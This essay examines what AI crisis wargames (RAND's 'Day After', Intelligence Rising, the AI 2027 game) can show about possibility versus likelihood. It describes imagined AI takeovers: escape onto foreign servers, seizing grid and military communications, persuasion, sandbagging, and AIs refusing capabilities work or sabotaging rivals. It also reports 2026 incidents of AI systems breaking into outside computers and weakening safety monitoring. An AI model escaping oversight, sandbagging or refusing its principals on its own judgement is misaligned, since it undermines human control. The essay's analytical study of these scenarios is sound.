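# What AI crisis games can show: possibility versus likelihood

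## AI crisis games and the claims drawn from them

An AI crisis game is an exercise in which people in assigned roles respond to an imagined emergency involving advanced AI. Players may act as the US president or the head of an AI company, and sometimes one plays the AI. The emergency is often a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. These games come from military wargames, which *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) dates to late eighteenth-century Prussia. Armies wanted a safe way to teach strategy. AI crisis games are also used for training, and for exploring situations that nobody has yet been in.

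People also draw conclusions about the future from these games. Some conclude only that an event could happen, while others make the stronger claim that it probably will, and the same session can be used to support either conclusion.

### How a game runs

An AI crisis game is usually a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion that fits within a day. Beforehand, the organisers set the premise, which is everything the players cannot change, such as how fast AI improves or that an AI has escaped. Players receive their roles, sometimes with a sheet describing what their character wants, and then hear the opening scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In its scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in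 Los Angeles, and the government does not know who launched it.

Play then goes in turns. In the early free-form game that Avin and colleagues ran, each turn represented one or two years. Players negotiated, took some actions in public and some in secret, and then got a "world update" from the facilitator, the person running the session. Organisers also introduce events that no player caused. Some happen by chance, such as an election decided by a die roll. Others are scripted in advance. For example, the second turn of the RAND exercise opens a week later with the news that the attackers were AI agents under nobody's control, and that they have begun to take over factories.

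Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' moves, such as whether the Chinese team succeeds when it tries to steal an American company's AI model. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. The facilitator may decide the outcome or roll dice. In a "matrix game", a table helps to score an action against the resources that the team puts behind it. Larger games may have a "white cell", one or more people who only referee. Some short games have no adjudication, because the players' decisions only inform the discussion and the story continues as written.

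In the debrief after the game, the facilitator reveals what stayed hidden during play, and the players say what surprised them and which rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues call this phase crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases. Those biases matter because much of what happens in a free-form game depends on how the facilitator sees the world.

In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session in which a dozen people played roles that included the president and the chief of staff. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, whose values were set by a dice roll at the start. The result was bad for the humans because the AI would put its own survival above doing what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

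Adler's session belongs to one of three families of games that recur in this debate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, built the game around *AI 2027*, its scenario of AI systems that speed up AI research until they surpass people by the end of 2027. Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, the game has had over 30 runs (complete playthroughs).

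Intelligence Rising is the oldest of the three. It grew out of a role-play that Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined in 2017. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies and compete to develop AI, often over ten to fourteen years of game time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games.

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, officials and experts spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council and advising the president on a crisis. Rich Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the total in the hundreds. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Not every scenario involves a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen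 and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports on a biological one.

### Five claims from one run

In an invented example, twelve people play for an afternoon. At the start of the game, an American company has an AI that does its researchers' work better than they do, and a dice roll has given the AI goals its makers did not want. In the second turn, the AI's player copies the system onto rented servers abroad. The president's team spends the third turn arguing with the company about whether to shut down its data centres. The facilitator rules that the shutdown comes too late, and by the end of the fourth turn the AI runs the power grid and the army's communications.

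Someone who hears about that afternoon might go on to claim any of the following, in rising order of strength.

1. "The AI took over in this run." This is a record of what happened in the room, and the notes can settle it.
2. "An AI could take over like this in the world." This adds that the steps the facilitator allowed are open to a real AI facing real institutions.
3. "The AI takes over in most runs." This adds a count: other groups have played the same game, and more often than not it ended in the same place.
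4. "If the premises held, an AI would probably take over." This adds that what is frequent in the game would also be frequent in the world, from the same starting point.
5. "An AI will probably take over." This adds a judgement on how probable the premises are.

A level 3 claim, like a level 1 claim, is about games, though people tend to hear it as close to a probability because it takes more evidence than a single run. A designer could write rules under which the AI wins every time by hypnotising the whole population over the radio. "The AI takes over in most runs" would then be true, even though a real AI could not take over like this. So a claim on the ladder does not always imply the claim below it.

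Many games never reach level 3. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), written by a wargaming practitioner, says that human games are expensive and normally get one or two runs with one group of players. AI can now play a scenario thousands of times with varied starting conditions and dice rolls, which makes level 3 much easier to reach. Reaching level 4 also requires a reason to think that the game resembles the world in the respects that decide the outcome, and more runs of the same game cannot provide that reason.

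The last step, from level 4 to level 5, is the easiest to miss because the premise is set before play begins. All four runs of RAND's exercise had uncontrolled AI agents loose in the world's infrastructure because RAND's researchers wrote them into the scenario, so the runs don't show that loss of control has a probability of 100%. Smith and colleagues don't claim that they do. They say it is "unclear how such a risk might manifest" and chose the scenario because people often describe the potential harm as very large.

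The distinction between possibility and likelihood also applies to remedies. The fact that an option exists does not mean it would probably work. In each of the four RAND runs, the players wanted to strike back at the rogue AI, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. The exercise did not establish whether any of these would work. Smith and colleagues report that the players were unsure how best to launch such attacks, and plan further runs to explore how new capabilities "might, or might not, help".

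Options also have their own version of level 3. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that games often go better when the players pause AI development before the most advanced systems arrive, but they add that such caution is "perhaps less realistic". A pause working in a game does not show that it would probably work among real governments, which would have to agree to it and keep to it.

### Words that hide the level

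People who write about these games use the word "plausible" in at least three ways, and they hardly ever label a claim as level 2. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the word weakly, in the level 2 sense, when they explain that scenario planning prepares people for futures that are "plausible but not necessarily likely". In a later footnote, they treat plausibility as a matter of degree, with "likely" as the next step up. They imagine a theft of AI secrets on the scale of Nazi Germany seizing the American atomic laboratories in 1944, and call it "not only very plausible but also, arguably, likely". The third use is psychological. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page lists among the game's purposes making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students, which can happen without any change in how probable they are.

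Girven says that for RAND the "goal is not prediction but preparedness", and describes the exercises as "staging plausible" crises. These statements are consistent if "plausible" means possible, but a reader who takes it to mean likely will still come away with a prediction.

"Could" is vaguer still, since it fits a chance of one in a million as well as a chance of nine in ten. The cure is to put a number next to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, did so before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. According to the text in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said that the automation of AI research "could happen any year now", and then that he personally would guess about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The guess may be wrong, but a senator can disagree with it, or ask where it comes from. With the first sentence alone, every listener would have had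 to fill in a number privately. (Kokotajlo presented the 50% as his own guess, by the way, and not as the result of a game.)

"Tends to", "generally" and "in most games" are suitable wording for level 3 as long as the sentence also mentions the game. The AI Futures Project does this when it writes that "Most iterations of the exercise finish with the development of superintelligence", which is AI far beyond human ability. But the mention is easily dropped. Under the heading "What they found", Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the developers of Intelligence Rising as warning that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". Anyone who reads that line outside the article, which is about a board game, will take it for an observed pattern in the technology industry.

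TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* opens with a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris, where the US team has just blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator tells the players that this has raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The word "odds" can mislead here, because it refers to the chance of an invasion within the game, which the moderator helps set.

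Avin and colleagues told their players that actions should be "realistic but not overly conservative", and suggested that one in ten of their actions be something they thought had a 10% chance of happening. This rule is quite sensible, because moves with a one-in-ten chance then occur about one time in ten, and players don't always choose the obvious move. But the 10% is the player's own guess about what, for instance, a Chinese defence minister would do, and most players have never met one. A move therefore counts as realistic if it fits someone's idea of the role.

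People can also confuse realistic detail with realistic frequency. A flight simulator can copy a cockpit exactly, but its engine fails whenever the instructor wants it to. A pilot who has had three engine failures in a week of training has learned a lot about engine failures but nothing about how common they are. Similarly, experienced players and well-researched briefings make the details of an AI crisis game realistic, but they don't show how likely its events are.

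### What an official needs to know

Some participants in these games make policy or run AI companies. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. In October, Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relayed an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were rehearsing scenarios in which the public and Washington turn against them after an AI disaster.

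Suppose an official leaves the invented run with two proposals to consider. One would pay for a written plan to isolate infected data centres and for a hotline to Beijing. The other would halt the training of large AI models for two years. The possibility that an AI could take over like this may be reason enough for the plan and the hotline, since they cost little and the harm would be enormous. The halt would cost a great deal, so the official has to weigh that cost against the harm it would prevent, which depends on how probable the harm is and how far a halt would reduce it. A probability of a few percent might be enough to justify the halt, but the official can't get that probability from the fact that the AI takes over in most runs.

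An official who mistakes that sentence for level 5 may halt an industry because of dice rolls and a facilitator's ruling. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and reject the hotline because game results are not forecasts, even though the case for the hotline never depended on a forecast that takeover was likely.

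## How a game can show that something is possible

The strength of the claim "an AI could take over like this" depends on what "could" means, even if it sounds modest beside any claim about likelihood. Philosophers distinguish several meanings, and a game can support the claim under some of them much better than under others.

### Possible in what sense?

An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. An AI that hypnotises the whole population over the radio is possible in this sense, as is nearly any coherent story that players can tell. Logical possibility is so easy to establish that it isn't worth running a game to show it.

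Physical possibility means consistency with the laws of nature, and in practice people also take the available equipment as given. In the invented run, the AI's player copied the system onto rented servers abroad. Suppose the system takes up two terabytes and the company's outgoing line carries one gigabit per second. Two terabytes is 16,000 gigabits, so copying takes 16,000 seconds, or almost four and a half hours. If the facilitator rules that the AI got out within an hour, the calculation shows that the ruling is wrong, however many times the game is played. A game may still prompt someone to do the calculation.

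An event is epistemically possible for a group of people if nothing they know rules it out. Twelve policy students in a game might let the AI seize the power grid, while an engineer who runs part of the grid would object that a certain switch only moves when someone drives out and turns it by hand. Games bear mainly on this kind of possibility. Verreault-Julien (2023) points out in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* that the less we know, the more is epistemically possible, so the group that finds the most ways for an AI to seize a power grid may be the one that knows least about power grids.

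The philosopher Gregor Betz distinguishes possibilities that someone has shown to be consistent with what we know from possibilities that nobody has ruled out yet. Most AI crisis games produce the second, weaker kind. If the facilitator allows a move and no player objects, the move has had perhaps half a minute of scrutiny from people who want to get on with the game.

Showing that the story is consistent with what we know takes more work after the game. Someone has to list the events as a chain of steps and, for each step, ask a person who knows the subject, such as a grid engineer, whether it is possible. The steps also have to be possible together. An AI may be able to rent servers abroad without anyone noticing, and it may be able to run thousands of copies of itself, but running that many would produce a bill that somebody would probably question.

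The players' choices, by contrast, really happen. When the president's team spends a whole turn arguing with the company, real people are failing to agree under time pressure. But the AI takes over the power grid only because the facilitator says it does. A run is therefore an observation of what these players chose and a record of what the facilitator thought would follow. A lot of confusion comes from treating the facilitator's opinion as an observation too.

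A game isn't needed to show that a step is possible if it has already happened. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their AI systems had broken into outside computer systems, and OpenAI also described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. These incidents show that some early steps in a loss-of-control story are possible, but they don't show this for later steps, such as keeping control of a power grid while a government tries to take it back.

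### Explaining how it could happen

In the 1950s, the philosopher William Dray described a kind of explanation that people want when something they thought impossible has happened. His example was a radio commentary on a baseball game. The commentator says the ball is going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. A listener who knows the fence is twenty feet high wonders how anyone could have caught a ball up there. The explanation is that the fielder climbed a ladder that led to the scorekeeper's platform.

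The ladder removes the listener's reason for thinking that the catch was impossible, which is all a "how-possibly" explanation has to do. It does not make the catch likely, because most fielders would not have thought of using it or would have reached the top too late.

A good run of an AI crisis game can also show that something is possible. Someone may believe that an AI could never take over because people would switch it off. In the invented run, the people who could have switched it off spent the critical turn arguing about whether to do so. This shows one way people could fail to stop an AI, even if most presidents would decide faster.

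Dray's fielder really had caught the ball, whereas the takeover in a game has not happened. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, uses the notions of possibility and actuality to separate how-possibly explanations from ordinary ones, which tell us how something actually came about. The two are easily confused in discussions of games. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, writes that wargames do not predict what will happen but can tell us "why and how one outcome or another occurred". That is true of the outcome within the game, but for the real world, the game only explains how such an outcome could occur.

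Making the game more accurate does not remove this limit. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a highly simplified model can accurately represent both a cause and its supposed effect and still offer only a possible explanation of the effect. A game might capture how slowly a real White House decides and how a real blackout spreads without showing whether the slow decision would lead to the blackout.

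It also matters whether anyone can inspect the explanation. Verreault-Julien's work on deep neural networks examines how-possibly explanations produced by a process that people don't understand. A facilitator's hunch is somewhat similar. If the facilitator announces that the shutdown comes too late but can't say why, the players have an outcome without an account of how it came about. If the facilitator says that technicians need three days to visit every site and the AI needs only two to finish copying itself, the players can check both numbers. The same applies to games in which language models play all the roles. Even a thousand runs don't explain how an outcome is possible if nobody can inspect the reasons behind it.

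Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls wargaming "more a craft than a discipline" and says it has no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is fatally flawed. Too often, according to Rubel, organisational politics decides whether a prominent game counts as a success. A reader who hears that a game "showed" something should therefore ask for the reasons behind the two or three rulings that decided the outcome, because outsiders have little else to judge it by.

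### What one run can refute

Many beliefs about what is impossible are beliefs that nobody would do a certain thing, such as "No president would leave a rogue AI running while arguing with a company." This claim covers everyone who might hold the office, so a single exception refutes it. One run of a game can therefore be good evidence against the claim, even though one run is far too little to estimate how often presidents would act this way.

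Strictly, though, the run refutes only a narrower claim, because the exception is a person who played the president for an afternoon, under those premises and against those other players. Applying the result to real presidents requires assuming that the player resembles a president in whatever caused the delay. If the player delayed because they didn't know which agency could order a shutdown, we can learn little about presidents from the run, since a real president has staff who would know. The assumption is much more plausible if the delay came from two advisers who gave flatly opposite advice, since real advisers do this too.

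Players are also freer than office-holders to try out ideas. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes a 1987 essay by Schelling, an economist and strategist, who wrote that players in a game can experiment with ideas they are not ready to put their names to. This helps anyone looking for new options. But because players will not have to answer for what they do in a game, a player's readiness to bomb a data centre is weak evidence that a president would be ready to do so.

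A run in which something does not happen proves much less than a run in which it does. If the AI never tries to escape in ten runs, escape may be impossible, or all ten players may have had other plans or run out of time. (If the designers wrote the escape into the premise, the runs are no evidence either way about whether it is possible.) Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, recalls a remark by Admiral Chester Nimitz about the games at the US Naval War College. Nimitz said that nothing in the Pacific war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks late in the war. Even if he was right, an officer who had treated the games as a complete list of what Japan could do would not have expected those attacks.

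### Schelling and Levine at RAND

People at RAND argued over much of this in 1964, when the games were about crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on a blog about gaming, recounts how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated a series of drafts by internal mail. Levine criticised the games in "Crisis Games for Adults". Schelling defended them in "An Uninhibited Sales Pitch for Crisis Games", and Jones also defended them. Levine still thought the issues were relevant when he republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

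A RAND memorandum on its crisis games of the period lists Levine among the participants. According to A Horse of Peas (2007), he complained that the games combined "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The scenarios departed a long way from present events, and the players did not share the characteristics of the leaders they were playing. Levine thought the resulting biases compromised games even as a source of worthwhile hypotheses, which is about the least demanding use of a game.

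Levine also worried that after a game, the scenario people had played might become more real to them than the ones they had not explored, so that something merely plausible would come to seem probable. Other people might then use the result as evidence even though it isn't evidence. If the wording of a result lets someone read it as a confirmed policy conclusion, he wrote, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

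Schelling's defence starts from a strict definition. A game must have at least two separate groups that make decisions, and no group may have full access to what the others know, plan or have decided. Schelling argued that people need this separation to really misunderstand each other, call each other's bluff, or be unsure what the other side has already done. A single author who writes a misunderstanding into a scenario knows that it is one.

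He compared this to a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the picture can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show it to somebody else. Someone who devises a threat or a reassurance has the same problem. In the 1987 essay, Schelling described the American blockade of Cuba as Kennedy's best way of conveying his intentions to Khrushchev. In an AI crisis, Washington might shut down an American data centre to reassure Beijing and think the message obvious, but the officials who devised it would be the people least able to judge whether Beijing would see it.

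Intelligence Rising, with its rival teams and secret actions, qualifies as a game under Schelling's definition. RAND's "Day After" exercises don't, because they have only the president's advisers and no opposing team. Schelling's best argument for crisis games therefore doesn't cover these exercises. They may still be useful for other reasons, such as finding out where the advisers disagree.

Schelling's most famous argument is the "impossibility theorem" of the 1987 essay, which says that nobody, however rigorous their analysis, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling offered this as the one quality that separates games from ordinary analysis. He conceded that analysis could in principle reach the same results without the other attractions of games, such as the way they motivate people.

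The theorem is true, but it supports less than Schelling wanted. It shows that one person needs other people, and a sceptical colleague who reads the plan would meet that need. But the colleague can't produce a real misunderstanding between two sides that are keeping things from each other, so the case for games rests mostly on Schelling's point about separate groups.

Some evidence suggests that separate groups do produce what Schelling said they would. A Horse of Peas' *Perception and misperception in gaming* (2010) relays an account by Jon Alterman, who played on the American team in a policy game. By the third move, the team believed that its allies were looking to it for leadership and doing just what it had hoped. In the discussion afterward, the allies explained that they had been following their own interests all along, and that American actions had, if anything, made it harder for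 them to comply. The American team probably would not have discovered this by thinking longer, because it was content with its own explanation.

A similar example comes from a story that circulates among players of AI crisis games. The Western side's AI shared the humans' goals, but the other players did not know that. Whenever they tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. This horrified the other Western players, who thought it was misaligned (pursuing goals that its makers did not want). The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI. A lone scenario writer might not think of a safe AI that frightens its own side by being cautious.

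Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by suggesting that a usable scenario set three or four years ahead could be built from current newspapers, adding only future equipment. For example, the conflict between Israel and the Arab states would probably still exist in 1970, and so would the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. He claimed only that such games were better than some other ways of choosing future weapons, such as refighting the last war.

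He was right about both quarrels. But his method works because the equipment is a minor part of the scenario, and in an AI crisis game it is the main part. Today's newspapers are a fair guide to how the US and Chinese governments will regard each other in three years, but a much poorer guide to what an AI more capable than any existing system will want or be able to do.

The objection that players are poor substitutes for those they represent is also harder to answer for AI games than it was for Cold War games. A retired diplomat can imitate a foreign minister fairly well, but nobody has experience of being a misaligned superintelligence, so the person who plays one has to work from theory and fiction. If that player hesitates, it is evidence about the player's theory of AI, whereas a human team's hesitation is at least weak evidence about human teams.

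Levine still seems too strict about hypotheses. An unrealistic game can produce a correct idea, and people can check that idea by other means, as they would any other. Games should be judged by whether they yield enough good ideas to justify the trouble they cause, and the RAND memorandum judged their cost moderate compared with other research techniques and with the importance of the subject. Schelling's arguments do not answer Levine's worry about readers, because the same game can produce both a new idea and a misleading summary.

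Later writers on wargames continued to disagree about how much to expect from them. In a 1994 passage quoted in A Horse of Peas, William Schwabe of RAND wrote that a game's output "is not a forecast, solution, or rigorous validation". Murphy, an Air Force officer and mathematician, argues against the common belief that wargames cannot test hypotheses. Both are right about possibility. A run can test, and can refute, the hypothesis that nobody in a certain role would ever do a certain thing, but it does not validate any view about what such people usually do.

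### The AIs that refused to build their successors

Many stories about loss of control assume that AI systems will keep building more capable AI systems until the result is a superintelligence. A participant in an online discussion described a tabletop exercise in which all the AIs were misaligned, and they more or less refused to start this process because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences.

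People fear a more capable AI because they cannot be sure it will share their goals. A misaligned AI has goals too, and if nobody has worked out how to give a successor the goals its builder wants, the AI may not know how either. It might then hand the future to a successor that shares neither humans' goals nor its own. This gives an AI that cares about its goals a reason to delay building one.

The game gives an explanation, of the kind Dray described, of how misaligned AIs might not race ahead, which is useful to someone who thought they were bound to. The players' refusal is only as realistic as their idea of a misaligned AI, so the exercise was not an observation of AI behaviour. At most, it refutes the claim that nobody playing a misaligned AI would choose to stop. The argument the players found is worth more than that refutation, and anyone can examine it without the game, as the others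 in the discussion did.

One objection was that the AIs would be under the same pressure as people. An AI may expect that if it holds back, another company's AI will go ahead anyway, so holding back would achieve nothing. AIs would also be under strong pressure to believe whatever keeps them productive, for instance that existing alignment techniques will probably work on their successors.

The reply was that humans rush ahead largely because they are unsure whether the danger is real or how great it is. As AIs get better at thinking, that uncertainty should fade for the very AIs that could build the successor or help coordinate a stop. This addresses the convenient beliefs only if clear thinking outweighs the pressure to be productive. It addresses the rival company less well, because an AI can be certain of the danger and still expect a rival to go ahead. The refusal is most convincing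 if the rival's AI is just as clear-sighted and the two AIs have some way to trust each other.

Another objection was that the refusal makes sense only if alignment is nearly impossible to solve. If the problem is only slightly too hard for humans, a slightly more capable machine might solve it and then build a successor that it can control. Someone answered that if a company's AI works on alignment when the company has told it to work on capabilities, the argument for caution has evidently succeeded. That may be so, but it does little to help the humans if the AI is misaligned, because the AI would then know how to build a superintelligence that shares its goals instead of theirs.

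The discussion also covered an *AI 2027* game in which the American AI refused to do any more work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. The Trump administration and its allies had taken over the AI company. The AI was still willing to sabotage China's progress. Its values followed the company's specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave, so it was not misaligned in the way the others were. But it did not trust the company's new leaders to share those values. A participant doubted that the exercise was realistic, because it had started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

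This doubt doesn't undermine the claim that an AI with those values could refuse to work for leaders it distrusts, since the claim assumes the values. But it is a serious objection to expecting the same refusal from the AI that a company actually builds, which may have worse values. To refuse, the misaligned AIs in the other exercise needed only goals of their own and little confidence that they could control a successor, not good values.

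## What the designers decide before play begins

The complaint about an optimistic mix of AI values applies to every such game, because someone always chooses the AI's starting values or sets the odds for the dice roll that determines them. An outcome that depends on this choice can't be evidence that the choice was realistic.

An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The script of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise includes rogue agents, so they would appear in every run even if no real AI agent could ever escape. Someone who put the chance of an escape at 5% beforehand should therefore still put it at 5% afterwards, however many times the exercise is run.

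The choice of premise may be weak evidence that a scenario is plausible, because researchers presumably don't spend months on one they find absurd. But a reader can get that evidence from the briefing paper without anyone playing the game.

### Tracing an outcome to its source

Designers shape a game in four ways and leave the rest to the players. They write the premises, set the odds of any random draws, choose who will rule on the players' moves and how, and write the role instructions, which can specify how competent a character is as well as what they want.

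A rough test is whether something would still happen if the players sat in silence for the whole session. If it would, it comes from the designers or the dice. In the invented run, the AI would still have been better at research than the company's staff, and a dice roll would still have left it with bad goals. But there would have been no argument over the data centres and no ruling that the shutdown came too late.

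Rulings are easy to overlook because players remember them as events. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, describes a game run in Washington that follows *AI 2027*. The AI went openly rogue, and the players shut it down internationally and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In a discussion at the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone, so they had lost.

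The players decided to unplug the servers, which is weak evidence that people with government experience might do so. The defeat was only what the people in the room expected to happen next, and it did not take place even inside the game. They may well have been right, but they could have formed the same opinion without playing the game.

Facilitators rarely have time to work out a ruling properly. Someone who had played both the AI Futures game and a shorter one wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies. They felt that both games depended too much on the game master's quick decisions.

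Outcomes are even harder to trace when a language model runs the game. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) lists "adjudication opacity" among the failures of such games and points out that the model's words determine both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulation. If one model writes the escape plan and also rules that it works, it is hard to tell how much of the escape came from the plan and how much from the ruling.

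### Starting in April 2027

The AI Futures exercise lasts four hours and has eight to fourteen players, who have included researchers from AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. In the scenario they start from, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and research is speeding up on both sides.

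The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027 because it regards that as the last point in its scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Its staff think that major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, and that no AI company is likely to have security good enough to stop China. They also expect the race to tighten and major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027. This is a sensible point to bring in players, because forecasters who no longer know what governments will do may learn something from watching players make those decisions.

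Each of these reasons is a claim about likelihood, though, and needs evidence from outside the game. The thirty or more runs that began with stolen weights, for example, are not evidence that a theft is likely. Kokotajlo offered some outside evidence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, where he called it "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's weights. People who work on security at the companies had told him that China had probably got in already. He also said that the companies avoid some precautions, such as keeping research teams from talking to each other, because these would slow them down against their rivals. This evidence is informal, and he acknowledged that nobody had surveyed everyone at the companies.

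Small changes to the starting position may matter a great deal. In *AI 2027*, as 80,000 Hours retells it, China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027, and the American company finishes the superhuman coder, Agent-3, in March, which leaves China one model behind. In the AI Futures Project's short description of the game, China can run the superhuman coder too. If that description is exact, the American team starts with a smaller lead than in the scenario. A president with no lead might be more willing to make a deal, or might be more frightened and race harder. Runs from one starting position can't show what would have happened from the other.

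The start date also explains much of how the runs end. As Adler describes the game, AI abilities improve at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts, and another player put the start at about nine months before superintelligence. If the players did nothing, superintelligence would arrive on schedule. The AI Futures Project's report that most runs end with superintelligence therefore shows that most groups of players did not prevent it. It is not evidence that AI will improve that fast, and some of the experts in 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027* doubt that it will. One expects a longer gap between the automation of research engineers and the arrival of vastly superhuman AI.

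The other endings depend on the setup and the players to varying degrees. According to the AI Futures Project, cyberattacks always occur in the game, which opens with stolen weights and two hostile governments. (Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse, also builds in a race, because its teams start as competitors.) Sometimes the governments are too slow, and power passes to the leading company. Taiwan is invaded in some runs, and a few escalate to a third world war. These last outcomes depend more on the players, since somebody has to order an invasion, and they show what some people will do once the designers have put them in a race.

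### The odds on the dice

In some runs the AI follows human intentions and in others it is misaligned. In Adler's session, this depended on a dice roll. Adler and the designers both believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so it makes sense to leave the AI's values to chance. But the designers still choose the odds of each outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a die makes the AI misaligned on four of its six faces, and that a misaligned AI takes over in three runs out of four while an aligned one never does. Over many runs, the AI takes over half the time, because 4/6 × 3/4 = 1/2. If the designers relabel the die so that only two faces mean misalignment, the share falls to a quarter, even though the players behave as before. The overall share therefore depends on how the designers label the die, as well as on the play and facilitator's rulings that produce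 the three in four.

Rolling dice to decide whether the AI is misaligned is still better than declaring that it is. The human players, like a real government, can't be sure what they are facing. The designers also have to commit to a probability, which other people can dispute.

Adler raised a problem that dice can't solve. The AI is supposed to become a superintelligence, but Adler's plans for it were probably all worse than those a superintelligence would think of. In this respect, the game may make takeover look harder than it would be. A facilitator can compensate by letting mediocre plans succeed, but then the facilitator is also deciding how strong the AI is.

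*AI 92 behind the curve* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes how dice rolls shaped an early version of the game. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, as Sam Altman, until a die roll settled a power struggle over a combined US AI project, then played Elon Musk. The run ended well, but he says this was only because the alignment roll had given the AIs something close to true morality. He considers misaligned AIs far more likely in such a scenario, and thinks they would have brought the game to a bad end because the pause the players eventually agreed to was too loose to work.

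His verdict on the misaligned AIs is about a run that nobody played. Even so, this account is much more informative than the equally accurate "the humans won," because readers can tell from it how much weight to give the happy ending.

Mowshowitz did learn one thing from the players. At some point they decided to trust the AIs and accept that everyone was doomed if the AIs were misaligned, and he found this choice more tempting than he had realised. The AIs only had to seem helpful, without manipulating anyone, because each player expected the others to delegate to AIs and win. That reasoning depends on the premise that an AI's help is decisive. The dice don't explain it, and it doesn't depend on the AIs' real values, which the players could not see.

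Mowshowitz had also heard that the game was rather hopeful in key ways the one time people with something like a national security background played it, and he wanted to know whether that would happen again. Such people may know something about governments that AI researchers don't, or they may have had a lucky die roll.

### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

Someone who has played the AI Futures exercise twice described two runs with very different role instructions. In one, similar to a scenario called "Plan A", the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance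 of AI unacceptable. The players in the other human roles acted as they expected their characters to act in reality. The AI's player drew its goals from a mixture of aligned and misaligned ones, and the AIs won easily.

The player argued, roughly, that only Washington can prevent a takeover. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If it proposes a pause, China knows that the Americans could otherwise race and probably win, so China gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. If China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that don't care about the risk of takeover. In the game, China could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

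The argument may be right, and people can assess it without the game, but the two runs are weak evidence for it. Other things besides the role instruction could have changed between them, including the AI's goals and the players. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly by pushing for a deal early on. He agreed that its position was rough, but wanted to try again to see whether it could win. The player also pointed out that nine months left China very little time. So China may have lost because its position was weak, because it was played timidly or because it had too little time. To find out, the organisers would have to replay the game with a bolder China, or start it a year earlier, and keep everything else the same.

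The victory in the American version is easier to explain, because the designers had told the US team to want a pause and to be good at getting one. That instruction accounts for much of the result. The run offers some evidence that other governments, at least as these players imagined them, would go along with a determined United States, but none that a president would be determined. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its creators call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". One reader objected that it seems to assume that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028. A game with a cautious president starts from much the same assumption, so it can't be used to answer the objection.

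The player also came to think that an AI can take over by persuasion quite early in the game, before it is superhumanly persuasive. By that stage, everyone important needs an AI adviser, and the AIs can exploit any conflict between humans. But the player was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in these games.

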